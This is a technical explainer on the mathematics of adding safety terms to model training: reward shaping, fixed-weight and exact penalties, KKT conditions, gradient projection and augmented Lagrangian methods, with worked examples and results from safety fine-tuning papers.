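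Keeping the potential fixed is safe but may be stricter than necessary. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on Devlin and Kudenko's result to keep improving a potential throughout training. *Reward-Zero* (2026) warns that bonuses which change or depend on learned representations can violate the theorem's assumptions and bias the policy. The two positions are compatible, because if the code scores all of an answer with one version of the potential, the differences cancel within that answer, even if the next batch uses a new version. The potential must still depend only on the prompt and the text so far, and it must end at zero. In long agent runs, an update can arrive partway through, so the code must subtract the potential that was computed when the run reached each state.

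A potential can also change during a run because its inputs change. In *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026) have a language model split an agent's task into subgoals and score progress on the current one from 0 to 1, and they use the score as the potential. They prove that even badly wrong scores leave the optimal policies unchanged, but their formula uses the old subgoal for both states in a step. When the agent picks up a key, the potential for "get the key" may be 1. The next step then subtracts the potential for "open the door", which may be only 0.1. The agent keeps about 0.9, in effect a plain bonus for completing a subgoal, so a badly chosen subgoal could reward the agent for a detour. Scoring the new state with the new subgoal would fix this.

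The experiments couldn't have revealed the problem. The numerical check used fixed potentials in a three-state world. In the pilot run with a real planner, shaping was switched off to save computation. The agents in that run also never moved past their first subgoal, because the planner's wording never matched the keywords used to detect completion.

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, say that the reward functions language models wrote for their small game-playing agents "carry no policy-invariance guarantee", and that even a bonus the agent can collect only once may change which route it prefers. In one game with a key and a door, these rewards raised success from 2.3% to 97.6% after up to three rounds of revision. In a game about avoiding lava, success was 64.4% without added rewards, 38.2% with the first version and 54.4% after revision, though results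 varied widely between runs.

Chu (2026), in *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trains a shaping network on preferred and rejected answers from 64 tasks and freezes it before reinforcement learning begins, so the potential stays fixed as required. Chu writes the bonus for an answer as a sum of potential differences but doesn't require the final potential to be zero. A "conservation loss" measures how far the network departs from this form. The loss ended at 0.0034, and Chu acknowledges that the guarantee is exact only at zero. But because the final potential can be nonzero, any score for a whole answer fits the form, so even a loss of zero would not provide the guarantee.

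A second loss trains the network so that the combined reward ranks preferred answers above rejected ones. A prompt-only offset can't change that ranking, so this loss pushes the network away from the only kind of term the theorem allows. Chu also concludes that shaping can't make performance worse on average. Even a valid guarantee wouldn't imply this, as the results in Montezuma's Revenge showed.

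With GRPO, the shaping network raised an 8-billion-parameter model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of instruction-following, from 84.3% to 90.8%. Setting the final potential to zero would make Chu's proof valid, but GRPO would then subtract the whole term, and training would be exactly the same as without the term.

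## Fixed-weight sums and the conditions for a constrained optimum

Most safety terms are simpler than a potential. The developer computes a second loss, such as how far the model's answers to harmful prompts are from refusals, multiplies it by a fixed weight c and adds it to the task loss. *SafeGrad* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes this sum as the typical way to protect safety when a company fine-tunes a language model on a customer's data. A reward function with a fixed penalty for each accident has the same form, because the penalty subtracts a multiple of the expected number of accidents from the expected return.

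Adding a safety loss with a fixed weight c to the task loss usually moves the optimum. At a smooth task optimum, the gradient of the task loss is zero, so the gradient of the combined loss is c times the gradient of the safety loss. The point stays stationary only if the safety gradient is also zero there.

### How far a small weight moves the optimum

Suppose the task optimum is θ\*, a list of parameter values, and the safety term shifts it by a small amount δ. Let s be the gradient of the safety loss at θ\*. Let H be the Hessian of the task loss there, the matrix of second derivatives, which gives the rate at which each slope changes as the parameters move. The task gradient is zero at θ\* and about Hδ at the new point, where the safety term contributes about c·s. Training can stop where these add up to zero, so Hδ + c·s ≈ 0, which gives

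δ ≈ −c H⁻¹ s.

The weight c scales the shift, and −s is the direction in which the safety loss falls fastest. The inverse Hessian H⁻¹ makes the shift large where the task loss is nearly flat and small where it curves steeply. Suppose the safety slope is 1 for each of two parameters, while the task curvature is 2 for the first and 0.02 for the second. A weight of 0.1 then moves the first parameter by 0.05 and the second by 5. A shift of 5 may be too large for the approximation, which assumes the curvature and safety slope stay roughly constant along the way.

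The formula also implies that, for a small weight c, the safety loss falls in proportion to c while the task loss rises in proportion to c². In the running problem, where the task loss is (x − 2)² and the safety loss is the speed x, a weight of 0.1 lowers the speed from 2 to 1.95 and raises the task loss by 0.0025. A weight of 2 lowers the speed by 20 times as much and raises the task loss by 400 times as much. So a developer who tries a small weight and sees almost no loss of performance can't assume the same will hold at the weight they need.

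If the task loss is completely flat in some direction, H has no inverse and the formula fails. Even a tiny weight on the safety term can then move the parameters a long way in that direction without raising the task loss. This is harmless because the safety term only breaks a tie, as it does for the robot with two equally short routes.

### The KKT conditions

The KKT conditions, named after Karush, Kuhn and Tucker, describe a constrained optimum. Let f be the task loss and g a measure of danger that must not exceed ε. At a constrained optimum x there is a multiplier λ that satisfies four conditions:

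| Condition | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Stationarity | ∇f(x) + λ∇g(x) = 0 | The task gradient and λ times the danger gradient cancel |
| Primal feasibility | g(x) ≤ ε | x obeys the limit |
| Dual feasibility | λ ≥ 0 | Danger never counts as a benefit |
| Complementary slackness | λ(g(x) − ε) = 0 | Either x is exactly at the limit or the multiplier is zero |

In the running problem, g is x, ε is 1, and λ = 2 balances the task slope of −2. If ε were 3 instead, the task optimum at x = 2 would already satisfy the constraint, and λ would be 0.

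The conditions hold only under mild regularity assumptions, which exclude limits such as x² ≤ 0. Only x = 0 meets that limit, but x² has a slope of zero there, so no multiplier can balance the task slope of −4. Requiring a smooth measure of harm to be exactly zero often creates the same problem.

The stationarity condition is the same equation that a stationary point of f + c·g satisfies when c equals λ, which is the reason for using a weighted sum. Ramirez and colleagues give a short proof that the weighted sum works for convex problems, in which f and g curve upwards everywhere like a bowl. When c equals λ, the constrained optimum is a stationary point of the sum. The sum is also convex, and every stationary point of a convex function is a global minimum.

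Adding the term c(x − 1) to the running problem shows what happens at other weights. The slope of the combined loss is 2(x − 2) + c, which is zero at

x = 2 − c/2.

At c = 1 the minimiser is 1.5, which breaks the limit. At c = 2, the value of the Lagrange multiplier, the minimiser is 1, which is the constrained optimum. At c = 3 it is 0.5, slower than the limit requires. This overshoot happens because the term keeps decreasing as the speed drops below the limit, whereas a hinge penalty is zero there. The 1 in c(x − 1) doesn't affect the minimiser because it only subtracts a constant.

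The right weight depends on the rest of the problem. It would be 1 with a limit of 1.5, and 20 at the original limit with the task loss multiplied by 10. With a limit of 3 it would be 0, and any positive weight would slow the machine down unnecessarily. Finding the multiplier generally requires solving the constrained problem, after which the developer no longer needs the weight.

### A limit that no weight can reach

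Neural-network losses are not convex, so the right weight may not exist. Ramirez and colleagues show this with an example adapted from Degrave and Korshunova. The task loss is cos(x) for x between 0 and π/2, and the constraint is sin(x) ≤ ε. Since cos(x) falls as x grows, the best x is the largest one the constraint allows. For ε = 0.5 this is π/6, or about 0.52, where the task loss is 0.87 and the multiplier is 0.58.

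The weighted sum is cos(x) + c·sin(x). Its second derivative is negative throughout the range, so the curve is concave and its lowest point is at one of the ends. The sum equals 1 at x = 0 and c at x = π/2. Any weight below 1 therefore gives x = π/2, where sin(x) is 1 and the limit has no effect. Any weight above 1 gives x = 0, which is perfectly safe but has the worst possible task loss. At a weight of exactly 1, both ends are minima.

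Setting the weight to the multiplier, 0.58, doesn't help. The constrained optimum is then a stationary point of the sum, as the KKT conditions require, but it is a maximum. The sum is 1.15 there, compared with 1 at one end and 0.58 at the other, so gradient descent that starts slightly to either side moves away from it.

A graph of the attainable pairs of task loss and danger shows the general rule. Minimising a weighted sum of the two is like sliding a straight line across the graph, towards lower values, until it last touches an attainable pair. If the trade-off curve bulges towards higher loss and danger, as the quarter circle in this example does, the line never stops at the middle of the curve. Checking a real problem for such a bulge would require knowing the curve near the limit, which again means solving the constrained problem.

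The Lagrangian method, which Ramirez and colleagues use as their main alternative, keeps the weighted sum but adjusts the weight during training. The weight rises while the model violates the limit and falls while the model is within it. In the cosine example, the plain version also fails, either oscillating or getting stuck at an end of the range. With damped weight updates, the method converged to the constrained optimum at every limit they tested.

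### What it costs to find the weight

Even where a suitable weight exists, finding it takes work. Ramirez and colleagues used seven runs to search for a weight on the sparsity term for a small network that classified handwritten digits. They started with one weight that was too low and one that was too high, then kept narrowing the interval between them.

| Run | Weight | Connections kept | Training accuracy |
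|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 84.5% | 99.97% |
| 2 | 1 | 25.3% | 99.97% |
| 3 | 0.032 | 68.1% | 99.96% |
| 4 | 0.178 | 54.2% | 100.00% |
| 5 | 0.422 | 39.0% | 100.00% |
| 6 | 0.274 | 46.9% | 99.99% |
| 7 | 0.221 | 50.5% | 99.99% |

The search took seven runs because it aimed to land close to the limit. The second run already met the limit, and the accepted network exceeds it by half a point, within the one-point tolerance. Ramirez and colleagues write that the sparsest network lost performance because of its sparsity, but its training accuracy equals that of the densest. The search does show how poorly a weight predicts the result, since a thousandfold increase in the weight reduced the number of connections by a factor of only about three.

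Precision matters more in the second test. A linear classifier had to separate 400 points, 200 in each of two classes, while giving the first class an average probability of at least 70%. Because only half the points belong to that class, meeting the limit costs accuracy. None of the 20 weights tried between 0 and 100 came within a percentage point of the target. A weight of 1 gave an average probability of 54%, and the next weight, 2.15, gave 75% with an accuracy of 74%. At weights of 4.6 and above, accuracy was about 50%, no better than chance.

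The Lagrangian method also has a setting to choose, the step size with which it adjusts the weight. Ramirez and colleagues tried the same 20 numbers for it, and 15 of them reached the target with an accuracy of 84%. The score of 15 to 0 slightly overstates the method's advantage, because step sizes and weights are different quantities and the same grid may not suit both. The method settled on a weight of 1.83, between the grid values 1 and 2.15, and Ramirez and colleagues concede that a finer search might have found a fixed weight that works. The lasting advantage is that a poor step size mostly affects how quickly training reaches the limit, whereas a poor fixed weight makes training converge to a different point. Each Lagrangian run took about 5% longer than a fixed-weight run in this test, and under 2% longer in the sparsity test.

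### When the aim is a preference

Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that fixed weights fit existing training code and often give acceptable results after moderate tuning. They also note that constrained training can oscillate or diverge, especially when constraint estimates come from small batches of data, and that the damping that prevents this adds settings to tune. A model that satisfies a constraint on its training data may also violate it on new data, although a penalty does not prevent this any better.

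The more basic reply, which they accept from the start, is that many safety aims are preferences rather than limits. A company may want its chatbot to give fewer alarming answers to medical questions, but a limit of 2% would be arbitrary, and allowing none would make the chatbot useless to worried patients. The weight then expresses how much task performance the company would give up to have one fewer alarming answer.

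This also changes what the cosine example shows. If a designer would trade cos(x) for sin(x) at the rate c, then jumping to one end of the range is the right answer, because every point in between is worse by the designer's own standard. The example counts against fixed weights only when someone uses the weight as a substitute for a limit. Many developers probably do, since they choose the weight based on the safety level it produces rather than how much they value that safety.

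### When one setting minimises both losses

A fixed weight does no harm if the task and safety losses don't compete. If some parameter setting minimises both the task loss f and the safety loss g, then for any positive c, every minimiser of f + c·g also minimises both losses.

The proof takes three steps. Let f₀ and g₀ be the lowest values of the two losses. The sum can't go below f₀ + c·g₀, and the shared minimiser reaches that value, so it is the minimum of the sum. Any other minimiser x must reach it as well, which means that

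(f(x) − f₀) + c(g(x) − g₀) = 0.

Neither bracket can be negative, so both are zero. The argument holds without convexity or smoothness, whatever the size of the weight.

The guarantee is weaker if a setting only comes close to minimizing both losses. If it comes within 0.01 of each minimum and the safety loss has a weight of 0.1, then by the same argument, the safety loss at the optimum of the sum is guaranteed only to be within 0.11 of its minimum. With a weight of 1, the bound is 0.02.

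Large networks can often fit their training examples almost perfectly, so they may come close to a shared minimum on training data. The sparsity search is a small example, in which training accuracy stayed near 100% whether the network kept a quarter of its connections or most of them. A shared minimum is impossible when the data contradict each other, as when the customer's data contain an answer to a harmful prompt and the safety data contain a refusal of the same prompt. The model that minimizes the sum then refuses that prompt with probability c/(1 + c), where c is the weight on the safety term. This probability is 50% at a weight of 1 and 90% at a weight of 9.

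Yi and colleagues measured how much the two losses conflict when a customer's data contain harmful examples. They computed the cosine of the angle between the task gradient and the safety gradient, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The cosine was 0.02 on harmless data, meaning the losses hardly interfered, but it fell to −0.05 when a quarter of the data was harmful and −0.16 when all of it was. Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *NeuronGuard*, found conflicting gradients in a large fraction of steps even though the task was ordinary sentiment classification. Their safety loss is stricter, because the model has to refuse harmful requests even with its most safety-relevant neurons switched off.

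Even a perfect fit to both sets of training data would be weak evidence of how the model behaves on new prompts. Many parameter settings fit the same examples but behave differently elsewhere, and all of them count as equally good in the proof. In one method that Yi and colleagues tested, the developer mixes safety examples into the customer's data. The fine-tuned model gave unsafe answers to 3.1% of new harmful prompts with 5% harmful data, and to 37.5% with 25% harmful data. Its accuracy on the customer's task stayed at about 94%, so measuring task accuracy alone would not have revealed the change.

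### Changing the step instead of the weight

Several recent methods respond to conflicting gradients by changing the direction of each training step. When the task gradient has a component that opposes the safety gradient, a small step to reduce the task loss raises the safety loss. Gradient projection subtracts that component. The remainder is perpendicular to the safety gradient, so a small step along it changes the safety loss only by an amount that shrinks with the square of the step size.

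Projection can also change where training stops. Suppose the task loss is (x − 2)² and the safety loss is x², so the machine is safest standing still. Their plain sum, with a weight of 1, has its minimum at x = 1. Between x = 0 and x = 2, the two gradients point in opposite directions, and because there is only one variable, projection removes a gradient entirely.

SafeGrad, the method of Yi and colleagues, projects the task gradient and always keeps the safety gradient. In the example, only the safety gradient is left, so x moves toward 0 however small the safety weight is. In general, the SafeGrad step is zero only where both gradients are zero. Where the losses conflict, the safety loss takes full priority, and the weight no longer determines how much safety is traded for task performance. The experiments are consistent with this, since SafeGrad's rate of unsafe answers rose only from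 3.3% to 4.2% as the harmful share of the data rose from 5% to 25%. Projection may not be the only cause, because SafeGrad also trains the model to match the original model's full output probabilities on the safety prompts.

Projecting both gradients reduces them to zero in the example, so x stops where the conflict begins. *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (2020), which introduced this method, proves that for two tasks with a convex total loss, training converges either to the minimum of the sum or to a possibly worse point where the gradients directly oppose each other. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) notes that the method has no clear objective at each step, which makes its convergence hard to analyse in general.

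These stopping points are Pareto stationary. *Multilingual Fine-Tuning via Localized Gradient Conflict Resolution* (Hoang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) defines a Pareto stationary point as one where some weighted average of the gradients, with no negative weights, is zero. The constrained optimum is Pareto stationary because dividing the first KKT condition by 1 + λ gives such an average. Every other x from 0 to 2 in the example is Pareto stationary too, so a method that stops at the first such point it reaches could find the constrained optimum only by chance. MGDA, an established method, always stops at Pareto stationary points. CAGrad, another established method, changes the step direction but stops only where the plain average of the gradients is zero, so it has the same stopping points as an equally weighted sum.

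When the two gradients conflict, NeuronGuard picks one at random and projects only that one. In the example, x moves towards 2 on some steps and towards 0 on others, and hovers around 1. In general, the step averaged over the random choice is zero only where the two gradients cancel or are both zero, which are the stationary points of the plain sum. Random projection therefore changes the path of training and adds some noise, but it doesn't introduce new stationary points.

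Projecting the gradients made a large difference in practice. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on sentiment classification and attacked it by switching off safety neurons. With the plain sum, accuracy was 59% and the attack succeeded 80% of the time. With both gradients projected, accuracy was 66% and attack success was 22%. With random projection, they were 92% and 4%. The plain sum did worse on both measures, whereas a different balance between the two objectives should have improved one of them. This suggests that the problem was in the training run rather than in the optimum of the sum.

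In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead protect the model's general abilities from safety training. They compute gradients on small sets of data about helpfulness and truthfulness, then use projection to remove any component along those gradients from each safety step. Training then stops where the safety gradient is a linear combination of the ability gradients, which is the stationarity condition for minimising the safety loss while holding each ability loss fixed. But each step preserves the abilities only to first order, and nothing corrects the errors that build up. In one comparison, a Llama model's score for following instructions fell from 67.3% to 57.1% after ordinary safety training and to 60.3% with projection. The ability gradients also go out of date. In another test, projection protected accuracy on factual questions when the code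 recomputed these gradients every five steps, but not when it used the initial ones throughout.

Qi, Wang and colleagues (2026) object in *ASCENT* that removing every task component in safety-relevant directions throws away useful ones. ASCENT keeps the components that help safety and shrinks the harmful ones without removing them. Shrinking alone can't change the stopping points, because the smaller step is zero only where the original task step is zero. But every 16 steps, ASCENT adds a step of fixed length in the direction that improves safety most. Because the length is fixed, the model never comes to rest. In the running example, if each task step removes a tenth of the distance to 2 and each safety step lowers x by 0.5, x ends up cycling between about 1.39 and 1.89. A different learning rate would give a different cycle, whereas for an ordinary loss a small enough learning rate affects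 only the speed of training.

In the experiments, ASCENT improved both safety and task performance over the original model for all four models and all four tasks. On news classification with the Llama model, ordinary fine-tuning gave 94.0% accuracy and a 39.0% attack success rate, while ASCENT gave 95.0% and 2.5%. Qi and colleagues also varied the interval between safety steps. On the same task, taking a safety step every 4 steps instead of every 24 lowered the average attack success rate across the four models from 9.0% to 3.9%, but also lowered average accuracy from 94.4% to 92.5%. Shortening the interval thus trades performance for safety, much as increasing a fixed safety weight does.

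## Penalties that give the constrained optimum at a finite weight

In the running problem, large weights on the fixed term c(x − 1) slowed the machine more than the limit required. A penalty on the violation alone avoids this. The violation is max(0, x − 1), which is zero at speeds up to 1 and equals the excess above that. Multiplying it by a weight κ gives a hinge penalty, named for the kink in its graph, and the combined loss becomes

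(x − 2)² + κ·max(0, x − 1).

Above the limit, the slope of this loss is 2(x − 2) + κ, which is zero at x = 2 − κ/2. For κ below 2, this point is above the limit and minimises the loss. At κ = 2 the minimiser reaches 1, and it stays there for every larger weight. At κ = 3, for example, the slope is −2 just below the limit and 1 just above it, so the loss rises in both directions from the limit. The weight no longer has to equal the Lagrange multiplier; it only has to be at least as large. If the limit were 3, the hinge would be zero at the task optimum, and no weight would slow the machine down.

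Practitioners often square the violation, which removes the kink. With the quadratic penalty ρ·max(0, x − 1)², the slope above the limit is 2(x − 2) + 2ρ(x − 1), so the minimiser is (2 + ρ)/(1 + ρ).

| Weight | Minimiser with the hinge | Minimiser with the quadratic penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.33 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.25 |
| 9 | 1 | 1.1 |
| 99 | 1 | 1.01 |

With the quadratic penalty, the minimizer gets closer to 1 as ρ grows but does not reach it at any finite ρ. The textbook chapter *Penalty and Augmented Lagrangian Methods* explains why this happens with every smooth penalty on the violation. The penalty is zero at the limit and never negative, so if it is smooth, its slope there is also zero and cannot balance the task slope of −2. Smooth exact penalties exist, but they require estimating the multiplier at every point, which takes a lot of computation.

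### How large the weight has to be

Burke (1991), in *An Exact Penalization Viewpoint of Constrained Optimization*, traces exact penalties to the big-M method of linear programming, which charges a large price M for each unit by which a solution breaks a constraint. Eremin in 1966 and Zangwill in 1967 extended the idea to nonlinear convex problems. Let the constraints be gᵢ(x) ≤ 0, and let the penalised loss be

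P(x) = f(x) + κ Σ max(0, gᵢ(x)).

Suppose f and all the gᵢ are convex, and the constrained optimum x\* has multipliers λᵢ. If κ is larger than every λᵢ, then P has the same minimisers as the constrained problem.

The proof is short. By the KKT conditions and convexity, x\* minimises f + Σλᵢgᵢ, and the value there is f(x\*). For any x, therefore,

f(x\*) ≤ f(x) + Σ λᵢgᵢ(x) ≤ f(x) + λ_max Σ max(0, gᵢ(x)),

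where λ_max is the largest multiplier. If x breaks a limit, replacing λ_max with the larger κ makes the right side strictly bigger, so P(x) is above f(x\*). If x meets every limit, P(x) is just f(x). The minimisers of P are therefore the points with the lowest task loss among those that meet the limits.

If the weight exactly equals the largest multiplier, points that violate the constraint can tie with the constrained optimum. For example, if the task loss is −x, where x is speed, and the speed limit is 1, the multiplier is 1. At κ = 1, every speed above the limit gives the same penalized loss as the limit itself.

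Mangasarian (1983), in *Sufficiency of Exact Penalty Minimization*, proves the theorem in this form. The multipliers exist if some point strictly satisfies every nonlinear constraint and also satisfies the linear ones.

With several constraints, the threshold depends on how the penalty combines the violations. Suppose the multipliers are 3 and 4. If the penalty adds the violations, the weight has to exceed 4, the larger multiplier. If the penalty counts only the largest violation, the weight has to exceed 7, the sum of the multipliers. If the penalty uses the Euclidean length of the violations, the threshold is 5, the Euclidean length of the multipliers. In general, if the penalty uses a norm of the violations, the threshold is the dual norm of the multipliers.

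Without convexity, the result is only local. Burke recounts that Han and Mangasarian showed in 1979 that if a strict local minimum of the constrained problem satisfies a constraint qualification, it is also a local minimum of the penalised loss for any weight above a finite threshold. For limits of the form gᵢ(x) ≤ 0, their qualification requires a direction in which every gᵢ that equals zero at that minimum decreases at a nonzero rate.

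### What fails without these assumptions

Burke proved that a finite weight exists locally exactly when the problem is calm, meaning that loosening the limit by a small amount u lowers the best nearby task loss by at most some constant times u. That constant then works as the weight. In the running problem, loosening the limit from 1 to 1 + u lowers the best loss from 1 to (1 − u)². The drop is 2u − u², which is at most 2u, so the constant is 2.

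The limit x² ≤ 0 is not calm. Loosening it to x² ≤ 0.0001 allows x = 0.01, which lowers the task loss from 4 to 3.9601. That reduction is 399 times the loosening, and the ratio grows without bound as the loosening shrinks. With a hinge on x², the combined loss is (x − 2)² + κx², and its minimiser, 2/(1 + κ), is not zero for any finite κ. The hinge acts as a quadratic penalty here because the measure of harm, x², has zero slope at x = 0.

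A developer can fix this by penalising |x| instead, which gives the constrained optimum at any weight of 4 or more. A finite weight is also enough if the constraint allows a small tolerance, but the weight needed grows as the tolerance shrinks, from 19 for x² ≤ 0.01 to 199 for x² ≤ 0.0001.

When the problem isn't convex, a weight above the multiplier may still be too small to make the constrained optimum the global minimum. In the earlier example with task loss cos(x) and limit sin(x) ≤ 0.5, no weighted sum had its minimum at the constrained optimum, x = π/6. A hinge penalty on the violation, with weight κ, can put the minimum there. Once κ exceeds the multiplier, 0.58, π/6 is a local minimum with a combined loss of 0.87. But the combined loss at π/2, the unsafe end of the range, is κ/2, which is lower until κ reaches 1.73, so a weight of 1 is too small.

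Sometimes no finite weight makes the constrained optimum a global minimum of the penalised objective. *Penalty and Augmented Lagrangian Methods* gives an example whose essential part is minimising −5x² subject to x = 1. With a penalty of 20·|x − 1|, x = 1 is a local minimum, but a run that starts above x = 2 moves away from it forever, because −5x² eventually falls faster than any penalty proportional to the distance from x = 1 can rise.

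### KKT points survive, but training can stop elsewhere

Gradient training finds stationary points, so it matters which ones a penalty creates or removes. A hinge-penalised loss has no gradient at a kink, so its stationary points are defined as the points where no direction decreases the loss to first order.

A penalty has KKT preservation if the KKT points of the constrained problem are stationary points of the penalised one. The hinge penalty has this property for every KKT point whose multipliers are no larger than κ. In the running problem with κ = 3, the hinge's slope at the kink can be taken as any value from 0 to 3, and a slope of 2 cancels the task slope of −2. In a non-convex problem, the KKT points may include poor solutions, and the penalty preserves those as well. KKT points can also have different multipliers, so a weight large enough to preserve one may be too small to preserve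 another.

The converse holds only at feasible points, meaning points that meet the limits. *Exact penalty methods with adaptive discretization for nonsmooth semi-infinite optimization* (2026) proves that a feasible stationary point of the penalised problem is also stationary for the constrained problem, with a multiplier of at most the penalty weight. A penalised loss can also have stationary points that break the limits.

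Suppose the task loss is (x − 1)² and the danger must not exceed 0.5. The danger is |x| for x below 2.5 and 1 + |x − 4| above that, so it has a local minimum of 1 at x = 4, which is twice the limit. The constrained optimum is x = 0.5, with a multiplier of 1. With a hinge weight of 2, gradient descent in small steps reaches 0.5 from any starting point. With a weight of 10, a run that starts above 2.5 ends at 4, because moving left from 4 raises the penalty by more than it lowers the task loss. There the task loss is 9, compared with 0.25 at the constrained optimum, and the danger is still above the limit.

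The point x = 4 is an infeasible stationary point because it breaks the limit, but no small move reduces the violation. Raising the weight further only makes the sides of the dip steeper. In this example, a larger weight created the dip, which is absent for weights between 1 and 3. *A unifying theory of exactness of linear penalty functions II* (2018) describes such cases as pathological, because a larger weight normally brings the penalised problem closer to the constrained one, but nothing rules them out for a neural network.

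*A Unifying Theory of Exactness of Linear Penalty Functions* (2018) gives a condition that excludes these traps. Let L be the fastest rate at which the task loss can change. Suppose that from every point that breaks a limit, some small move reduces the violation at a rate of at least a > 0. Then a weight above L/a leaves no infeasible stationary points. The dip fails this condition because no small move from its bottom reduces the violation. *MoSSP* (2026), a penalty method for noisy gradients, requires a similar assumption to exclude such traps.

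Developers can rarely check such a condition for a neural network, but they can start from a model that already meets the limit. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Distribution Matching*, use a simple bound of this kind. If the combined loss at a checkpoint is no higher than at a starting model with no violation, then

violation at the checkpoint ≤ (fall in task loss since the start)/κ.

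The bound holds even if the problem isn't convex and training hasn't finished. In the example, a run from x = 0 starts with a task loss of 1, so at a weight of 10 its violation can't exceed 0.1 unless the combined loss rises above its starting value. The violation in the dip is 0.5, so the run can't end there without such a rise.

### Choosing the weight

The threshold depends on the multipliers, which the developer usually learns only by solving the constrained problem. For convex problems, Mangasarian gives an upper bound that needs less information. If a point meets every limit with a margin of at least m, the multipliers add up to at most the difference between its task loss and the task loss at the constrained optimum, divided by m. In the running problem, x = 0 has a task loss of 4 and a margin of 1, so the bound is (4 − 1)/1 = 3. A developer who doesn't know the constrained optimum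 can use 0 as a lower bound on its task loss, which gives 4. Both are safe choices because they exceed the true threshold of 2.

The threshold also depends on the units of the safety measure. If the developer records the machine's speed in units ten times as large, every violation becomes a tenth as large and the weight must be ten times as large. *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (2026) reports this effect in an experiment where an agent had to avoid holes. When each hole counted for less, the penalty weight had to be larger to produce similar results.

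Without a bound, practitioners usually multiply the weight by 5 or 10 whenever the solution still breaks the limit. According to *Penalty and Augmented Lagrangian Methods*, nonsmooth penalties fell out of favour during the 1990s because their weights were hard to choose. Interest has since returned, partly because these penalties can handle degenerate problems, such as those where the usual constraint qualifications fail. Newer rules for updating the weight also appear to have largely solved the problem of choosing it, at least in some implementations.

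Choosing a huge weight makes training harder. With the quadratic penalty, the curvature above the limit in the running problem is 2 + 2ρ. Gradient descent diverges if its step size exceeds 2 divided by the curvature, so at ρ = 999 the step size has to stay below 0.001. Suppose the model also has a second parameter that the limit doesn't affect, with a curvature of 2. At a step size of 0.001, this parameter needs about 1,150 steps to cover 90% of the distance to its best value, compared with 11 at a step size of 0.1. Such a loss is called ill-conditioned. *PENEX* (2025), which tries a squared penalty in neural-network training, notes that the weight has to be a compromise for this reason.

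A hinge is hard to optimize because its slope jumps at the limit. In the running problem with a step size of 0.1, gradient descent never settles at 1. It keeps crossing the limit, moving between 0.9 and 1.2 at κ = 3 and between 0.2 and 1.2 at κ = 10. Shrinking the step size during training fixes this, but a developer who stops the run early may get a speed well below the limit and wrongly conclude that the penalty moved the optimum.

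### Hinges in language-model training

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) applies a hinge penalty to the average harmfulness of a language model's answers. The training objective is the average reward for helpfulness minus κ·max(0, average cost − d), where a classifier assigns the cost and d is the limit. Most of the constrained safety training methods that *Every Sample Counts* (2026) reviews also limit an average, which allows a few very harmful answers if the rest are harmless enough.

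Pandit and colleagues cite exact penalty theory, but their theorem does not establish exactness. It states that if rewards lie between −R and R, a weight of at least R/ε keeps the average cost below d + ε, where d is the cost limit. By this bound, removing the violation entirely would take an infinite weight. The stated weight is also too small by a factor of two. Suppose R = 1, ε = 0.1 and the weight is 10. An answer with a reward of 1 and a cost 0.15 above the limit scores 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, which beats an answer exactly at the limit with a reward of −1. If these are the only two answers, the best policy exceeds the limit by 0.15, more than the 0.1 the theorem allows.

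The threshold theorem gives a stronger result for an idealised model that can adopt any policy. Average reward and average cost are then linear in the policy's probabilities, so the problem is convex. Suppose the limit is 0.1 and a policy of always refusing has an average cost of 0.02. Ignoring the KL penalty, Mangasarian's bound limits the multiplier to at most 2/0.08 = 25, and any weight above 25 removes the violation completely. A real network can't adopt every policy, so the result doesn't apply to it directly.

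In practice, Pandit and colleagues chose a moderate weight by trial. On 120 new jailbreak prompts (prompts written to get around a model's safety training), their model gave 14 unsafe answers, compared with 98 for a model trained with the Lagrangian method. This is weak evidence about the effect of the hinge, because they also replaced the classifier that supplies the cost and used their own classifier to judge the answers. Human judges compared the two models' answers to 1,172 prompts and rated their model's answer more harmless in 677 cases and the other model's in 455.

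Wang and colleagues use a hinge to preserve a model's preferences between tokens during fine-tuning. At each position in the training text, they take the original model's ten highest-rated tokens, leaving out the correct one. The hinge penalises the new model only when it narrows the gap between two of these tokens. On new text, ordinary fine-tuning reversed the original order of 15.4% of the pairs, while the hinge at a weight of 1 reversed 5.7%. Accuracy on a mathematics test was 28.0% after ordinary fine-tuning and 54.6% with the hinge.

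In a separate series of runs, raising the weight above 3 reduced the reversals further but lowered the scores on mathematics and programming. The remaining reversals therefore didn't mean that the weight should have been higher. Satisfying the constraint exactly was the wrong target because preserving the old preferences was only a means to better performance here.

### Augmented Lagrangian methods

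An augmented Lagrangian method combines a quadratic penalty with an estimate of the multiplier, so the weight can stay moderate. In the running problem, each round minimises

(x − 2)² + λ(x − 1) + ρ(x − 1)²,

and then adds 2ρ(x − 1), the slope of the quadratic penalty at the solution, to λ. With ρ = 9 and λ starting at 0, the first round gives x = 1.1, as the quadratic penalty alone does. The estimate λ rises to 1.8, and the second round gives 1.01. It then rises to 1.98, and the third gives 1.001. The quadratic penalty alone would need a weight of 999 to get that close.

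The estimate λ moves the point at which the penalty begins. Apart from a constant, the two added terms equal ρ(x − 1 + λ/(2ρ))². Once λ reaches 2, the penalty starts at a speed of about 0.89 instead of 1, which exactly offsets the quadratic penalty's tendency to leave the speed above the limit. For an inequality constraint, the method applies the square only above the shifted starting point and keeps λ at or above zero.

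The quadratic term also helps where the plain Lagrangian method fails. In the cosine example, the constrained optimum was a maximum of the weighted sum even at the correct weight, and Ramirez and colleagues needed damped updates to reach it. Adding ρ(sin(x) − 0.5)² adds upward curvature to the sum, and for ρ above about 0.77 the constrained optimum becomes a local minimum.

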